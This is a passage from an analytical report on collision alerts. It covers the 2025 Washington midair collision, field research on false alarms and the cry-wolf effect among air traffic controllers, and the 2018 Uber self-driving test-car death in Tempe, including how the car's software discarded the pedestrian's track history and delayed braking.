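The conflict alert uses three algorithms, which check for conflicts between aircraft on straight paths, conflicts involving manoeuvres, and aircraft that are close together. The controller sees and hears the same alert whichever algorithm triggers it. Two aircraft that are already moving apart can therefore produce the same alert as two that are about to collide, and the controller has to examine the tracks to tell the difference.

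Tower staff told investigators that they heard the alert often. Radar replays of the 18 minutes before the accident show five activations. Controllers also said that the alert sounded for aircraft on diverging paths and continued after they had dealt with a conflict. The NTSB cites an estimate that 81% to 87% of conflict alerts are nuisance alerts and warns that such high rates may desensitise controllers.

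Close encounters were part of normal traffic at this airport. From October 2021 to December 2024, airplanes and helicopters came within one nautical mile horizontally and 400 feet vertically of each other an average of 390 times a month, or about 15,000 times in total. None of these encounters ended in a collision. Not all of them would have triggered a conflict alert, but they gave controllers much experience of aircraft coming close and passing safely.

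The helicopter route made it even harder to tell a safe pass from a dangerous one. A helicopter flying at the route's maximum altitude of 200 feet over the east bank would pass only about 75 feet below a jet on the normal path to runway 33. The permitted errors in a helicopter's barometric altitude system can add up to more than 100 feet, so an alert rule that uses barometric altitude could hardly have distinguished a routine pass from a collision by height. The collision happened at about 278 feet, and the helicopter crew probably believed they were below the 200-foot limit. The NTSB listed the FAA's placement of the route first in its probable cause, and included the limitations of the cockpit alerting systems among the contributing factors.

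The report recommends that the FAA improve the conflict alert system so that its alerts reflect the severity of the conflict, and then train controllers to use the improved version. An FAA manager testified that the software could use different colours or sounds for the three algorithms. This would be a fairly crude measure of severity, because the proximity algorithm can react both to aircraft that are moving apart and to aircraft that are about to collide.

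It is hard to say how much a better alert would have helped on the night. The NTSB expects one to reduce controllers' mental load and probably their reaction time, but this controller reacted within six seconds. A better alert might have helped more by changing what he did next, since a distinctive sound for imminent collisions could have prompted him to order a turn at once. The sound would need to be rare to have that effect, but new colours and sounds do not reduce the number of alerts, and the recommendations do not set a target for that number.

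### Alerts in the two cockpits

The jet carried TCAS (traffic alert and collision avoidance system), which works independently of the control tower. It queries the transponders of nearby aircraft and estimates where they are. If one comes too close, TCAS gives a traffic advisory, in which a voice says "Traffic, traffic" and the aircraft's symbol changes on the display. For a more urgent threat, it can give a resolution advisory, which tells the pilots to climb, descend or level off. Airline pilots normally follow a resolution advisory even if it contradicts the controller.

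The jet's crew received a traffic advisory 19.2 seconds before impact. Their airline's manual told them to look for the traffic but not to manoeuvre on an advisory alone. The captain was then turning to line up with the runway at about 450 feet, and the first officer was monitoring the approach and another airplane that was taking off. If the first officer had looked at the display, he would have seen a symbol one mile ahead and 200 feet below. Outside, the helicopter's lights were hidden among the city's for another nine seconds, and the helicopter hardly seemed to move because it was on a collision course.

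The controller's radio calls may also have reassured the pilots. They could hear him ask the helicopter about a CRJ and then approve visual separation, which implied that the helicopter crew had seen them and would keep clear.

No resolution advisory followed, because TCAS suppresses them when an airplane descends below 900 feet. Its designers set this limit because aircraft waiting on the ground used to trigger nuisance advisories in airplanes that were coming in to land. Newer transponders can report whether an aircraft is on the ground, but nobody lowered the limit. The wind shear software on the DC-9 at Charlotte had a similar flaw.

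Investigators asked five of the airline's pilots at what altitude TCAS stops giving resolution advisories, and only one knew. A pilot who does not know the limit could take the absence of a resolution advisory as a sign that the threat is minor.

The NTSB also simulated the encounter with ACAS Xa, a successor to TCAS. Its standards have been complete since 2018, but no airline uses it yet. ACAS Xa would have given the traffic advisory about eight seconds earlier. It has the same altitude limits as TCAS, so it would not have given a resolution advisory either. When the investigators lowered the limit to 300 feet in the simulation, the risk of a near-collision fell by more than 90%. Lower limits could cause more nuisance alerts close to the ground, so the NTSB has asked the FAA to evaluate such limits before requiring them.

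The helicopter had no built-in traffic alerting system, but its pilots had tablets with an app that could show aircraft broadcasting by ADS-B, as the jet was. In a simulation, the app gave a visual and an aural alert 48 seconds before impact. But a pilot would probably have had the tablet strapped to a thigh, below the normal instrument scan, and other pilots in the unit said they did not usually watch it when flying low. The helmets could not receive the app's sound, and the cabin was too noisy for the pilots to hear it directly from the tablet.

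| Seconds before impact | Alert | Recipient | Actual or simulated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 59 | Spoken position of the helicopter, from ADS-B | Jet's crew | Simulated |
| 48 | Tablet app | Helicopter's crew | Simulated |
| 35 | Second spoken position, from ADS-B | Jet's crew | Simulated |
| 27 | Traffic advisory from ACAS Xa | Jet's crew | Simulated |
| 26 | Conflict alert | Controller | Actual |
| 19 | Traffic advisory from TCAS | Jet's crew | Actual |

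### What ADS-B In could have added

The earliest alerts in the table come from ADS-B In, equipment that receives the positions other aircraft broadcast. US rules already require the transmitting equipment, ADS-B Out, in most busy airspace. Fifty-nine seconds before impact, ADS-B In on the jet would have announced "Traffic, 12 o'clock, low, three miles, descending". That announcement would have come 40 seconds before the actual traffic advisory and told the pilots where to look.

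For a receiver in the jet to produce an alert, the helicopter would also have had to broadcast its position, or a ground station would have had to relay it from radar, because alerts of this kind depend entirely on ADS-B information. The 48-second alert in the helicopter required only the jet's broadcast, which was working, but the tablet had no audio link to the pilots.

An ADS-B alert also gives no instruction to manoeuvre. Even if the jet's pilots had looked in the right direction a minute before impact, they might not have seen the helicopter against the city lights. But they would have had time to ask the controller about it or break off the approach. In airspace with an average of 13 close encounters a day, pilots could also expect many alerts about helicopters that would pass safely.

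After a 2019 collision between two sightseeing airplanes in Alaska, the NTSB recommended that the FAA require ADS-B In for air tours in busy areas. The FAA replied in November 2024, about two months before the Washington collision, that existing ADS-B requirements were adequate and that it would not pursue more at that time. At the NTSB's hearing on the Washington collision, an FAA official said the agency now supported requiring ADS-B In wherever ADS-B Out is mandatory. The NTSB recommended this requirement in its final report and added that the alerts must be audible to the crew.

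### The dispute in Congress

In December 2025 the US Senate unanimously passed the ROTOR Act, which would require ADS-B In. The Pentagon first supported the bill but withdrew its support days before the House voted, citing costs and security risks (CBS News, *House passes aviation safety bill in response to deadly midair collision*). In February 2026 the House voted 264 to 133 for the bill, one vote short of the two-thirds majority required under its fast-track procedure. Opponents objected that the bill addressed only one of the NTSB's main recommendations, and Representative Sam Graves argued against a mandate that "limits the aviation community to one technology" (AVweb, *House Fails To Advance ROTOR Act*).

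The House later passed its own bill, the ALERT Act, 396 to 10. It covers helicopter routes and controller training as well as cockpit equipment. AVweb's *House Committee Advances ALERT Act* reports that the committee's version would require the FAA to set a deadline no later than the end of 2031 for collision-mitigation technology, and that some operators could comply with portable receivers. The NTSB had criticised an earlier draft but said the amended one would address its recommendations. The main US airline pilots' union still wanted a full ADS-B In system in commercial aircraft, and victims' families said the technologies in the bill were not ready for the market.

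The families' argument about ACAS X had some merit, since the standards for its helicopter version were still in draft when the NTSB published its report and no hardware was available for the CRJ fleet. But the accident jet's model had no approved ADS-B In product either. American Airlines had already installed ADS-B In on more than 300 of its Airbus A321s, so availability varies by aircraft type.

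On 17 November 2026, Senators Ted Cruz and Maria Cantwell announced that the two chambers had agreed to require ADS-B In on civilian aircraft. UA.News' *US lawmakers agree to require air traffic data equipment* (2026) reports that the requirement would cover airliners, business jets and private aircraft in airspace where ADS-B Out is already mandatory. Funk's *Congress agrees on civilian plane locator mandate* (2026) reports that Congress had not yet passed the compromise and that the provisions for military aircraft were unresolved. Cruz said he believed the bill could pass by the end of the year. The military provisions affect how well the civilian requirement would work, because an airliner's new receiver may miss a helicopter that does not broadcast.

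## Do frequent false alerts make people ignore true ones?

After the Washington collision, the NTSB warned that high rates of nuisance alerts may desensitise controllers. This is a form of the cry-wolf effect, in which people respond slowly or not at all to a true alert because so many earlier ones were false. Some of the best-known evidence comes from hospitals. *Human Factors Analysis of Safety Alerts in Air Traffic Control* (Allendoerfer, Friedman-Berg and Pai, 2007) cites research showing that alarms in operating rooms can sound every four and a half minutes and that up to 75% may be false or useless. Watson, Russell and Sanderson found that anaesthetists responded to only 3.4% of alarms. Hospital staff told other researchers that they no longer responded to every alarm and sometimes missed critical ones.

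Air traffic controllers also hear a great many unnecessary alerts. It is much less certain that they miss true ones as a result.

### How the FAA estimated the share of nuisance alerts

Allendoerfer and colleagues did their study for the FAA after a midair collision and a near miss with an antenna in early 2006. In both cases the controllers seemed to have missed an alert or failed to respond properly. The study covered conflict alerts and low-altitude alerts, which warn that an aircraft is getting too close to the ground or an obstacle. The data came from en route centres, which control aircraft between airports, and terminal facilities, which control them near airports.

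The computers at 22 facilities had logged more than 48,000 alerts, too many to examine one by one, so the researchers requested voice recordings from the sectors (blocks of airspace) and hours with the most alerts. For 607 conflict alerts and 178 low-altitude alerts, they could check what controllers said from five minutes before the alert to five minutes after it. They counted any message that addressed the danger as a response, whether it was an order to turn or just information about the other aircraft.

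If the controller made no response and the aircraft still kept the required separation, the researchers classed the alert as a nuisance. They then added alerts that came too late to tell the controller anything new. About two thirds of the aircraft that received a response had received it before the alert. Applying that share to the alerts with a response reproduces their final estimates, apart from rounding:

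| Alert and facility | Alerts examined | No response | Response before the alert | Estimated unnecessary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conflict, en route | 231 | 62% | 25% | 87% |
| Conflict, terminal | 376 | 44% | 37% | 81% |
| Low altitude, en route | 46 | 91% | 6% | 97% |
| Low altitude, terminal | 132 | 61% | 27% | 87% |

The NTSB's figure of 81% to 87% for conflict alerts matches the last column. *Nuisance alerts in operational ATC environments* (Friedman-Berg, Allendoerfer and Pai, 2008) gives the four no-response rates as estimates of unnecessary alerts. The two sets of figures differ widely (44% or 81% for conflict alerts in terminal facilities), but the 2008 paper does not independently confirm the 2007 report.

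Many conflict alerts end too soon for a controller's response to have resolved them. A radio exchange about a manoeuvre takes about 11 seconds, and an aircraft on approach needs another 10 to 12 seconds to level off and start climbing, so a response can hardly take effect within 20 seconds. In en route facilities, 31% of conflict alerts ended within 12 seconds, and in terminal facilities 36% ended within 15. Either the danger went away by itself or the controller had already dealt with it. Some of these short alerts occur because the tracker lags and has not yet registered a turn that the controller ordered.

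### What a missing response can mean

A controller who deals with a conflict before the alert sounds has no reason to respond to it, so counting only later responses would wrongly record a failure to respond. The FAA study largely avoids this error because it counted earlier messages as responses. It could still miss unrecorded arrangements, such as a conversation between two controllers sitting side by side. Many flights also followed plans agreed in advance. About half of the aircraft in conflict alerts (52% in en route facilities and 43% in terminal facilities) had some special status, for example as military aircraft in reserved airspace or as training flights.

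A more serious problem is that the record looks the same whether a controller never noticed an alert or looked at it and correctly decided to do nothing. Allendoerfer and colleagues list both as possible reasons for a missing response. If a controller failed to respond because of the cry-wolf effect and the aircraft happened to pass safely, their method would count the alert as a nuisance. It could also misclassify a useful alert, if the alert led the controller to check the traffic and find that no message was necessary.

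The higher estimates are weaker still, because an alert can be useful even after the controller has responded to the conflict. At Washington, the controller had told the helicopter crew about the jet some 90 seconds before the conflict alert, so the alert would have looked redundant until the two aircraft collided.

None of the 1,573 conflict alerts in the selected hours led to an operational error, the FAA's term for a failure to keep aircraft the required distance apart. This is reassuring about routine operations, although with a sample of this size the true rate could still be as high as about one error in 500 alerts. The absence of errors also means that the study contains no case in which an error followed an ignored alert. Allendoerfer and colleagues acknowledge that their data do not show how nuisance alerts affected controllers' performance, and they take their evidence for desensitisation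 from other fields.

The response times are also hard to interpret. When a controller's first response to an aircraft came after the conflict alert, the median delay was 78 seconds for traffic information and 88 seconds for most kinds of instruction. A controller who had learned to distrust the alert might wait that long, but so might one who understood the situation and wanted to see how it developed before changing an aircraft's course. The researchers favour the second explanation. For low-altitude alerts, controllers waited about 38 seconds before giving an instruction, which suggests that they responded according to how urgent they judged the danger to be.

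### Comparing centres with different false alert rates

A direct test of the cry-wolf effect has to separate true alerts from false ones and look only at responses to the true ones. Wickens, Rice and colleagues (2009), in *False alerts in air traffic control conflict alerting system*, did this with radar data on 495 en route conflict alerts. They found 45% were false, ranging from 28% to 58% across centres. This is lower than the FAA's estimates because they counted an alert as true even if the controller was already resolving the conflict, which can make the alert a nuisance.

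Controllers at centres with more false alerts left more alerts unanswered, but there was no evidence that the additional unanswered alerts were true ones, or that these controllers responded more slowly. Suppose that controllers ignore every false alert and 10% of true ones. They would leave 35% of alerts unanswered at a centre where 28% are false, and 62% at a centre where 58% are false, even though they respond to the same share of true alerts at both. A companion paper, *Conflict Alerts and False Alerts in En-Route Air Traffic Control* (2009), covers 497 alerts from five facilities and also reports that higher false alert rates were not associated with more losses of separation.

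This is the best field evidence against the cry-wolf effect, but it can rule out only a fairly large effect. If the alerts were spread evenly over five centres, the two extreme centres would have had about 70 and 40 true alerts. If one true alert in five normally goes unanswered, a difference of less than about 15 percentage points between those two centres in the share unanswered could easily be due to chance. The centres may also have differed in traffic and training, which could have hidden an effect.

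Even at the best centre, 28% of alerts were false. If that is enough to make controllers somewhat slower everywhere, comparing centres would not reveal it. The study also counted a response only if an aircraft changed its trajectory. In the FAA recordings, 91% of the aircraft that received a response to a conflict alert were given traffic information or a warning, but only about a third were given an instruction. Radar data alone would miss most of these spoken responses.

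Allendoerfer and colleagues want the FAA to make reducing nuisance alerts a top priority, while Wickens and colleagues see no need for substantial changes to the algorithms. Their findings are still compatible, because an unnecessary alert interrupts a controller's other work, which is a problem even if the controller responds perfectly to the next true alert.

### An automatic tracker that people could choose to use

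Controllers normally have to work with whatever tracks the system gives them. *Use of an automatic tracker as a function of its reliability* (McFadden, Giesbrecht and Gula, 1998) describes a laboratory task in which people could choose how much of the tracking to hand over. Participants followed up to eight vessels on a simulated ship's display. Every 40 seconds the computer listed new sensor readings, including an average of about six that were only noise, and participants had to match each vessel to its new reading, a task called data association. Most could manage only about six vessels by hand in the time available. They could also assign vessels to an automatic tracker, which searched an area around each vessel's last position and chose the most probable reading.

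Eight people took part in the first experiment. The researchers varied the tracker's reliability by changing the size of its search area, without telling participants how reliable it would be in each run. With a tiny search area, the tracker could not follow any moving vessel. With the three larger areas, it correctly updated 53%, 70% and 78% of the vessels it was responsible for. Together, the person and the tracker followed 66% of vessels with the tiny search area, and 80%, 89% and 92% with the larger ones.

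A tracker that failed on almost half of its vessels still helped considerably. Participants used it less when it was less reliable, but none stopped using a working version entirely. In a second experiment with 20 people, the tracker's reliability changed between 89% and 60% halfway through. Seventeen of the 20 used the tracker about equally in both halves, although the researchers had expected use to fall with reliability, especially among those who had only six vessels to follow.

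One reason may be that participants could easily see when the tracker had lost a vessel. An X remained in the vessel's marker, and the participant could update it by hand without penalty. Identity switches were harder to notice. When two vessels passed close to each other, the tracker sometimes gave one vessel's reading to the other and continued tracking. Some participants left these errors uncorrected even though they had a feedback display, the vessel's plotted path often had a strange bend, and with the better trackers there was usually time to check.

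In the scenario with the clearest close passes, among the four people who used the tracker most, its wrong matches rose from 1.3% of targets with the least reliable working version to 10.9% with the most reliable. Among the four who used it least, they rose from 0.2% to 2.3%. These figures don't prove that trust made people careless. The heavier users gave the tracker more vessels and so more chances to make errors, and the larger search area that made it more reliable also let in more wrong readings. One uncorrected switch could also count as an error at every later update. But the experiment shows that people can fail to correct a tracker even when they have the time and information to do so.

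### 313 false alerts out of 315

Much higher false alert rates occur in real control centres. Diack, Blundell and Li (2024), in *The Impacts of Systematic False Alarms on Air Traffic Controllers' Situation Awareness*, examined all 315 conflict alerts that a system in West African upper airspace issued between January and November 2023. Three experienced controllers reviewed the alerts and found that only two met the system's own criteria for a conflict. The other 313, or 99.4%, were false.

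Most of these false alerts came from the tracker. The system received aircraft positions from radar and from ADS-B broadcasts but often failed to merge them, and in 229 cases it gave an alert for an aircraft and its own duplicate track. Another 29 involved only false positions and no real aircraft. The remaining 55 involved two aircraft that were far enough apart. The researchers link these to controllers' habit of closing an aircraft's flight record shortly before the aircraft leaves their airspace, which can trigger an alert with another aircraft just entering.

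The researchers also surveyed 26 controllers. Nineteen said the false alerts increased their workload, and ten said they reduced their awareness of the traffic. Seven said they usually inhibited the alerts because there were so many, while the other 19 analysed each alert before acknowledging it. The survey suggests that the cry-wolf effect exists, at least as a habit, but it does not show that anyone missed a true alert. There were only two true alerts in 11 months, so there was little opportunity to find out. No incident occurred, and the controllers had other, more accurate tools that predicted conflicts further ahead.

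A control centre may also switch off a troublesome alert. IFATCA's *Deactivation of Safety Nets* (2025), a working paper from the international federation of air traffic controllers' associations, describes a European approach control unit that turned off its conflict alert because technicians could not adapt it to the different separation rules there. A provider in South America used the sound of a ringing telephone for all its safety alerts and disabled the sound because it rang all day. In these places, false alerts reduced the response to true ones without any change in the controllers' trust. Controllers sometimes act on their own. Allendoerfer and colleagues mention an accident investigation that found a low-altitude alert speaker muted with paper and masking tape.

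IFATCA proposes a rule against deactivating such alerts except for technical reasons. By itself, this rule would not reduce the number of false alerts. Allendoerfer and colleagues suggest that controllers should be able to suppress an alert temporarily, and that it should return if the conflict persists or becomes more urgent. According to IFATCA, two countries in the Americas have a similar system, in which controllers can suppress an early warning. If their action proves insufficient, a second alert sounds, and they cannot suppress it until the aircraft are separated.

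### Alerts that state the danger in words

A different remedy is to make the alert more informative. The air traffic system used in Ireland and four other European countries makes the same four beeps for a conflict between aircraft, an aircraft too close to terrain and an aircraft near restricted airspace. In *The Impact of Alerting Designs on Air Traffic Controller's Eye Movement Patterns*, Kearney, Li and colleagues (2018) replaced the two middle beeps with the spoken word "conflict". They tested both versions in a simulator with 26 Irish controllers. Each controller handled 18 aircraft, encountered an unexpected conflict and heard only one version of the alert.

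In the 30 seconds after the alert, controllers who heard the word looked at more points on the screen (an average of 44 fixations against 35) and moved their eyes faster between them. The researchers interpret this as a quicker search for the relevant information, and they cite one of their earlier experiments, in which spoken alerts shortened response times.

Eight of the controllers who heard only beeps silenced the alert before they dealt with the conflict, because it annoyed and distracted them. Only two of those who heard the word did so, and both said they already knew what the problem was. The published averages imply that 10 controllers heard the beeps and 16 heard the word, so 80% of the first group silenced the alert first, compared with about 13% of the second.

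However, the alert in this experiment was true, and each controller heard it in a single session. Kearney and colleagues report that 12% of conflict alerts in the live system are false. In West Africa, a spoken alert would have announced 313 conflicts that did not exist. Controllers can tell from the word "conflict" what kind of danger is meant, but not whether it is real. If they heard the word every day for aircraft in no danger, they might learn to silence the spoken alert too.

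### Experiments with image recognition and driver warnings

It is uncertain how far these results apply to learned detectors. *How humans evaluate AI systems for person detection in automatic train operation* (2025) considers software that looks for people on or near the track. Earlier studies often found that false alarms harmed trust and performance more than misses did, but the paper points out that most of those studies used difficult detection tasks. When Madhavan and colleagues compared errors that people could easily recognise, false alarms and misses had similar effects on trust. The consequences of the errors may also affect people's judgement, since a false alarm on a train may only cause a delay.

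Trust is an imperfect guide to what people do. The train paper cites a 2025 experiment by Huegli and colleagues in which an object detector's mistakes reduced human performance but not trust. An operator's stated trust in a detector is therefore weak evidence that the two work well together.

*Decision-making efficiency with aided information* describes an experiment in which people made decisions with a reliable aid, an unreliable aid or no aid. The reliable aid improved accuracy on the difficult task but not on the easy one. The unreliable aid made no detectable difference on either. Similarly, in the tracking experiment of McFadden and colleagues, people who could follow many vessels by hand tended to use the tracker less. But in that experiment even the poor tracker was useful, probably because there were more vessels than a person could handle and any vessel the tracker followed saved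 work.

Studies of drivers conflict. *Can unreliable auditory hazard warnings help the driver* reports that participants watching road scenes ignored warning sounds once some were false alarms, whether overall reliability was high or low. Some earlier simulator studies found that more false alarms led to less compliance, while others found similar compliance at different false alarm rates. One found a benefit, because people who ignored an unreliable system suffered less when it missed a danger.

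### When people can tell that an alert is false

Differences in how easily people can recognise false alerts can explain much of the disagreement. In West Africa, controllers could often recognise them because they saw two labels on a single aircraft. A controller recorded in the FAA study explained to a pilot that the low-altitude alert went off on a normal approach because someone had entered the wrong altitudes in the system. Controllers can also use flight plans. If two aircraft are flying towards the same point from opposite directions and one is due to turn in 12 seconds, a conflict alert that ignores flight plans may sound, but the controller knows about the turn and can dismiss it. People who can sort alerts in this way can ignore many false ones and still respond to the true ones, which fits the results of Wickens and colleagues. But a true alert can look just like the usual false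 ones, as it may have at Washington, where helicopters and jets passed close to each other every day.

A person needs information that the alert rule lacks to recognise a false alert. Controllers have much of this information, including flight plans, their own instructions and what pilots tell them, and they often act before the alert sounds. But they usually see the same tracks that the rule uses, so they can correct a poor prediction more easily than a poor track. If an aircraft has no track, or two tracks have exchanged identities, the display and the alert are both wrong. The students in the experiment by Wiczorek and colleagues had even less information, only a blurred image and a coloured cue.

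Checking also takes time. An en route controller who waits 80 seconds after an alert sees six or seven new radar positions for each aircraft and can correct a hasty judgement. At Washington there were 26 seconds in all, and a driver may have only one or two. Earlier alerts allow more time, but alerting earlier produces more false ones. According to *Exploring False Warnings and Modalities for Emergency Vehicle Alerts and Their Impact*, a driver who has experienced a false alert may be less likely to comply with the next one.

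The cry-wolf effect should therefore be most dangerous when a person has not noticed the conflict, cannot easily verify it and has little time. Ordinary field data contain few such cases, but Wickens and colleagues found that controllers relied more on the alert system to detect conflicts that were hard to visualise than those that were easy, yet complied less with its alerts about them. The researchers suggest improving the alert for these conflicts in particular.

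## The Tempe test-car death of 2018, where the tracker discarded a pedestrian's history

On the night of 18 March 2018, a self-driving test car struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across North Mill Avenue in Tempe, Arizona. The car was a Volvo XC90 that Uber's Advanced Technologies Group had fitted with its own automated driving system. An operator sat at the wheel to watch the road and take over in an emergency. The car's sensors detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact, but the first audible warning came only 0.2 seconds before. Uber's engineers had deliberately built in one second of that delay because they were worried about false alarms.

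The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) reconstructs the crash from the car's records. The car had radars, cameras and a lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses. Software combined their readings, tracked each object and classified it as a vehicle, a pedestrian, a bicycle or "other". The NTSB says little about how the classifier worked but mentions that developers of such systems rely on machine learning, so the classifier was probably a trained model, unlike the radar trackers at LaGuardia and Washington.

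### Five seconds of changing labels

The software predicted an object's path from its earlier positions and from a goal that depended on its class. It predicted that a vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane would continue along that lane. An object classified as "other" had no goal, so the software predicted that it would stay where it was. Pedestrians had a goal only near a crosswalk. Elsewhere, the software could predict a crossing from a pedestrian's observed speed, but only if it continuously classified the person as a pedestrian, and it never classified the woman in Tempe as one.

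The car was in the right-hand lane, and she was crossing from its left.

| Seconds before impact | Speed (mph) | Classification | Predicted path | Event |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 44.3 | Vehicle | None | Radar detects her, about 350 feet ahead |
| 5.2 | 44.6 | Other | Standing still | Lidar detects her |
| 4.2 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Standing still | |
| 3.9 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Along the left lane | |
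| 3.8 to 2.7 | 44.7 | Switches several times between vehicle and other | Switches between standing still and along the left lane | |
| 2.6 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Standing still | |
| 2.5 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Along the left lane | |
| 1.5 | 43.8 | Other | Standing still, partly in the car's lane | Software plans to steer around her to the right |
| 1.2 | 43.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane | Steering around her is no longer possible; software holds back braking |
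| 0.2 | 40.5 | Bicycle | In the car's lane | Alert sounds; software plans a gradual slowdown |

The operator took the wheel 0.02 seconds before the car hit the woman at 39 mph, and braked 0.7 seconds after the impact. The car had slowed slightly before the impact because it was about to turn right at the next junction, not in response to the woman.

The sensors never lost her, but whenever her classification changed, the software stopped using her earlier positions and treated her as a new object. According to the NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, the predicted path of a reclassified object depended only on its new class. This had much the same effect as ending a track and restarting it under a new number, except that the software still had the old positions and ignored them. Discarding history can be justified, because the old positions would be misleading if the track had jumped to a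 different object. The NTSB does not say whether this was Uber's reason.

### The same pedestrian with and without a history

Suppose a car will reach a certain point on the road in four seconds. A woman level with that point is 15 feet to the left of the car's lane and walking towards it at 5 feet per second. (The numbers are simplified but close to those in Tempe.) One second ago she was 20 feet from the lane. If the software keeps both positions, it can estimate her speed and project it forward:

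speed = (15 − 20) / 1 = −5 feet per second

position when the car arrives = 15 − 5 × 4 = −5 feet

The minus sign means that she will be 5 feet inside the lane, in front of the car. Now suppose the software has just reclassified her and dropped the earlier position. It can't calculate a speed from a single position, so it assumes that she is standing still and will be 15 feet outside the lane when the car passes. If it reclassifies her every second, the two versions compare as follows:

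| Seconds until the car arrives | Her distance from the lane | Prediction with history | Prediction after a reset |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 15 feet | 5 feet inside | 15 feet outside |
| 3 | 10 feet | 5 feet inside | 10 feet outside |
| 2 | 5 feet | 5 feet inside | 5 feet outside |
| 1 | 0 feet | 5 feet inside | At the edge |

The software can predict the collision four seconds ahead if it keeps the pedestrian's history, but without that history nothing would prompt it to react until one second ahead, when she is about to step in front of the car. If the estimate of her walking speed were off by up to 1 foot per second, the four-second prediction would still place her between 1 and 9 feet inside the lane, which is a good reason to slow down.

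Keeping the history might not have been enough in Tempe. At 3.9 and again at 2.5 seconds before impact, the classification had held long enough for the software to have some history. It still predicted that the pedestrian would travel along the left lane, because it assumed that vehicles and bicycles would do so. The software apparently gave her sideways movement less weight than this assumed goal, although a few tenths of a second of history may also have been too little to show the movement.

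### One second of "action suppression"

At 1.2 seconds before impact, the software recognised an emergency, which Uber defined as one where avoiding a collision required braking harder than 7 metres per second squared (0.71 g) or changing the deceleration faster than 5 metres per second cubed. In an emergency, the software held back its braking for one second, which Uber called action suppression. During that second, it could check whether the hazard was real and look for another path, or the operator could take over. Uber told the NTSB that it was concerned about false alarms, which could have made the car brake or swerve violently.

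The operator got no alert when action suppression began. After the one-second suppression ended, the software would brake as hard as its limits allowed if this could still prevent the collision. Otherwise it would sound an alert and slow the car gradually, rather than brake hard to make the impact less severe.

Based on the recorded speeds, the car was about 73 feet from the woman when action suppression began. Stopping in that distance would have required braking at about 0.85 g, which was above the software's limit but below the 0.92 g that police calculated the car could achieve on that road. Full braking at that moment might therefore just have stopped the car in time, or slowed it to about 15 mph at impact if the brakes took a fifth of a second to respond. (The NTSB puts the last chance to brake earlier, about 2 seconds before impact. It seems to have counted back from the impact the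 2.1 seconds the car needed to stop, but a braking car also takes longer to cover the remaining distance.) When action suppression ended, the car was about 12 feet from the woman, and even with full braking it would have hit her at about 36 mph.

Removing the delay alone would not have helped much. The limit on how quickly deceleration could change meant that the software took 1.4 seconds to reach its own maximum braking. Even if braking had started at once, the car would probably have hit her at 30 mph or more.

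The software detected the pedestrian 5.6 seconds before impact. It predicted no collision for the first 4.4 seconds, then spent one second in action suppression, which left the operator 0.2 seconds to respond to the alert. Even an alert at the start of action suppression would have come too late for most people to respond. About 19 minutes earlier, the system had alerted the same operator that it was disengaging, and she took control three seconds later. If she had needed that long in an emergency, the alert would have had to come more than four seconds before impact.

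In the worked example, the software could give such an alert if it kept the woman's history. But it would also give nuisance alerts, as a very sensitive rule at LaGuardia would, because some people stop at the edge of the lane and wait.

### The factory system that Uber switched off

Volvo had equipped the car with a forward collision warning and automatic emergency braking, both of which could detect pedestrians. They worked when a person was driving but switched off whenever Uber's system took control. Uber and Volvo considered their systems incompatible because the radars used the same frequencies and the brakes could not prioritize one system's commands over the other's.

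Volvo later simulated the crash with its own system active, using 20 variations of the woman's walking speed and direction. The warning would have sounded 2.5 seconds before impact and the brakes would have engaged at 1.4 seconds. Even if the driver did nothing, the car avoided her in 17 of the 20 variations, because it slowed enough for her to walk clear. In the other three it hit her at less than 10 mph.

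The simulation assumed that the sensors worked ideally, and Volvo was testing its own product. However, Thatcham Research, a British vehicle-testing organisation, got similar results on a test track with the same model and a dummy pushing a bicycle. The car either avoided the dummy or slowed considerably. So the factory system would probably have saved the woman's life or at least made the impact much less severe. The NTSB concluded that Uber had removed a layer of protection without fully replacing it.

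### What the operator was looking at

The operator's phone was streaming a television show throughout the trip, according to records from the streaming service. Video from inside the car shows that she spent 34% of the time the car was moving on public roads looking down towards the bottom of the centre console, where she had put the phone. In the last three minutes she looked there 23 times. She last looked down about six seconds before impact, just before the sensors detected the woman, and looked up about five seconds later. She told investigators that she had been using the system's tablet, but its records show no input from her in the last 19 minutes.

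The NTSB estimates that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to notice the woman and react. She is visible in the car's dashboard video for only about two seconds, but investigators who visited the site at night found that the street lights made the road much brighter than it looks in the video. In a test, a police officer in the same car could see a colleague in dark clothes from 637 feet away. The officer was driving at 5 mph and expected to see someone, so an ordinary driver would probably have noticed the woman from a shorter distance.

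Until the autumn of 2017, Uber put two people in each test car, one to watch the road and one to take notes on the system's behaviour. It then installed a tablet to make note-taking easier and gave both jobs to one person, which allowed it to run more cars. The NTSB thought a second person could have spotted the hazard and would have reminded the operator of her duties.

Uber could have found out about the operator's phone use, because every car had a camera that filmed its operator. But supervisors rarely checked the recordings, and usually did so only after someone had reported a possible violation. Between April 2017 and February 2018 they still identified 18 operators who had broken the rule against using phones. Nine received more training and nine lost their jobs. The NTSB found no evidence that anyone had reviewed this operator's recordings before the crash.

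### Watching a machine that rarely fails

In Tempe the risk came from long periods in which nothing happened, rather than from the excess of alerts that causes the cry-wolf effect. The operator had completed the same route 73 times in automated mode. When a system seldom fails, people can become poor at monitoring it, which researchers call automation complacency. The NTSB cites a 1993 experiment by Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh on simulated industrial monitoring, a 2001 study of air traffic controllers by Metzger and Parasuraman, and its own investigation of a passenger ship that ran aground near Nantucket in 1995. It also cites Davies and Parasuraman (1982) for the finding that people are worse at detecting failures when failures are rare. An automated car may therefore become harder to supervise as it improves.

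This research gives good reason to expect an operator's attention to lapse, but it does not explain everything this operator did. She chose to start a television show, and the NTSB describes one of her long looks at the console, which lasted 26.5 seconds, as a clear example of deliberate distraction. But 18 known violations suggest that the problem was not confined to her.

The NTSB named the operator's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause. The contributing factors it listed were Uber's poor risk assessment and oversight, the impaired pedestrian's decision to cross away from a crosswalk, and Arizona's insufficient oversight. Green, in *Death By Uber 4*, finds it inexplicable that the report describes a loss of vigilance as inevitable and then names the operator as the probable cause. Prosecutors later charged the operator but not Uber.

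Green's objection matters for system design as well as for blame. Uber's engineers could hold back braking for a second only because they assumed the operator would act in the meantime. If they had expected her attention to lapse, they would have had to alert her much earlier or let the car brake by itself.

### What Uber changed

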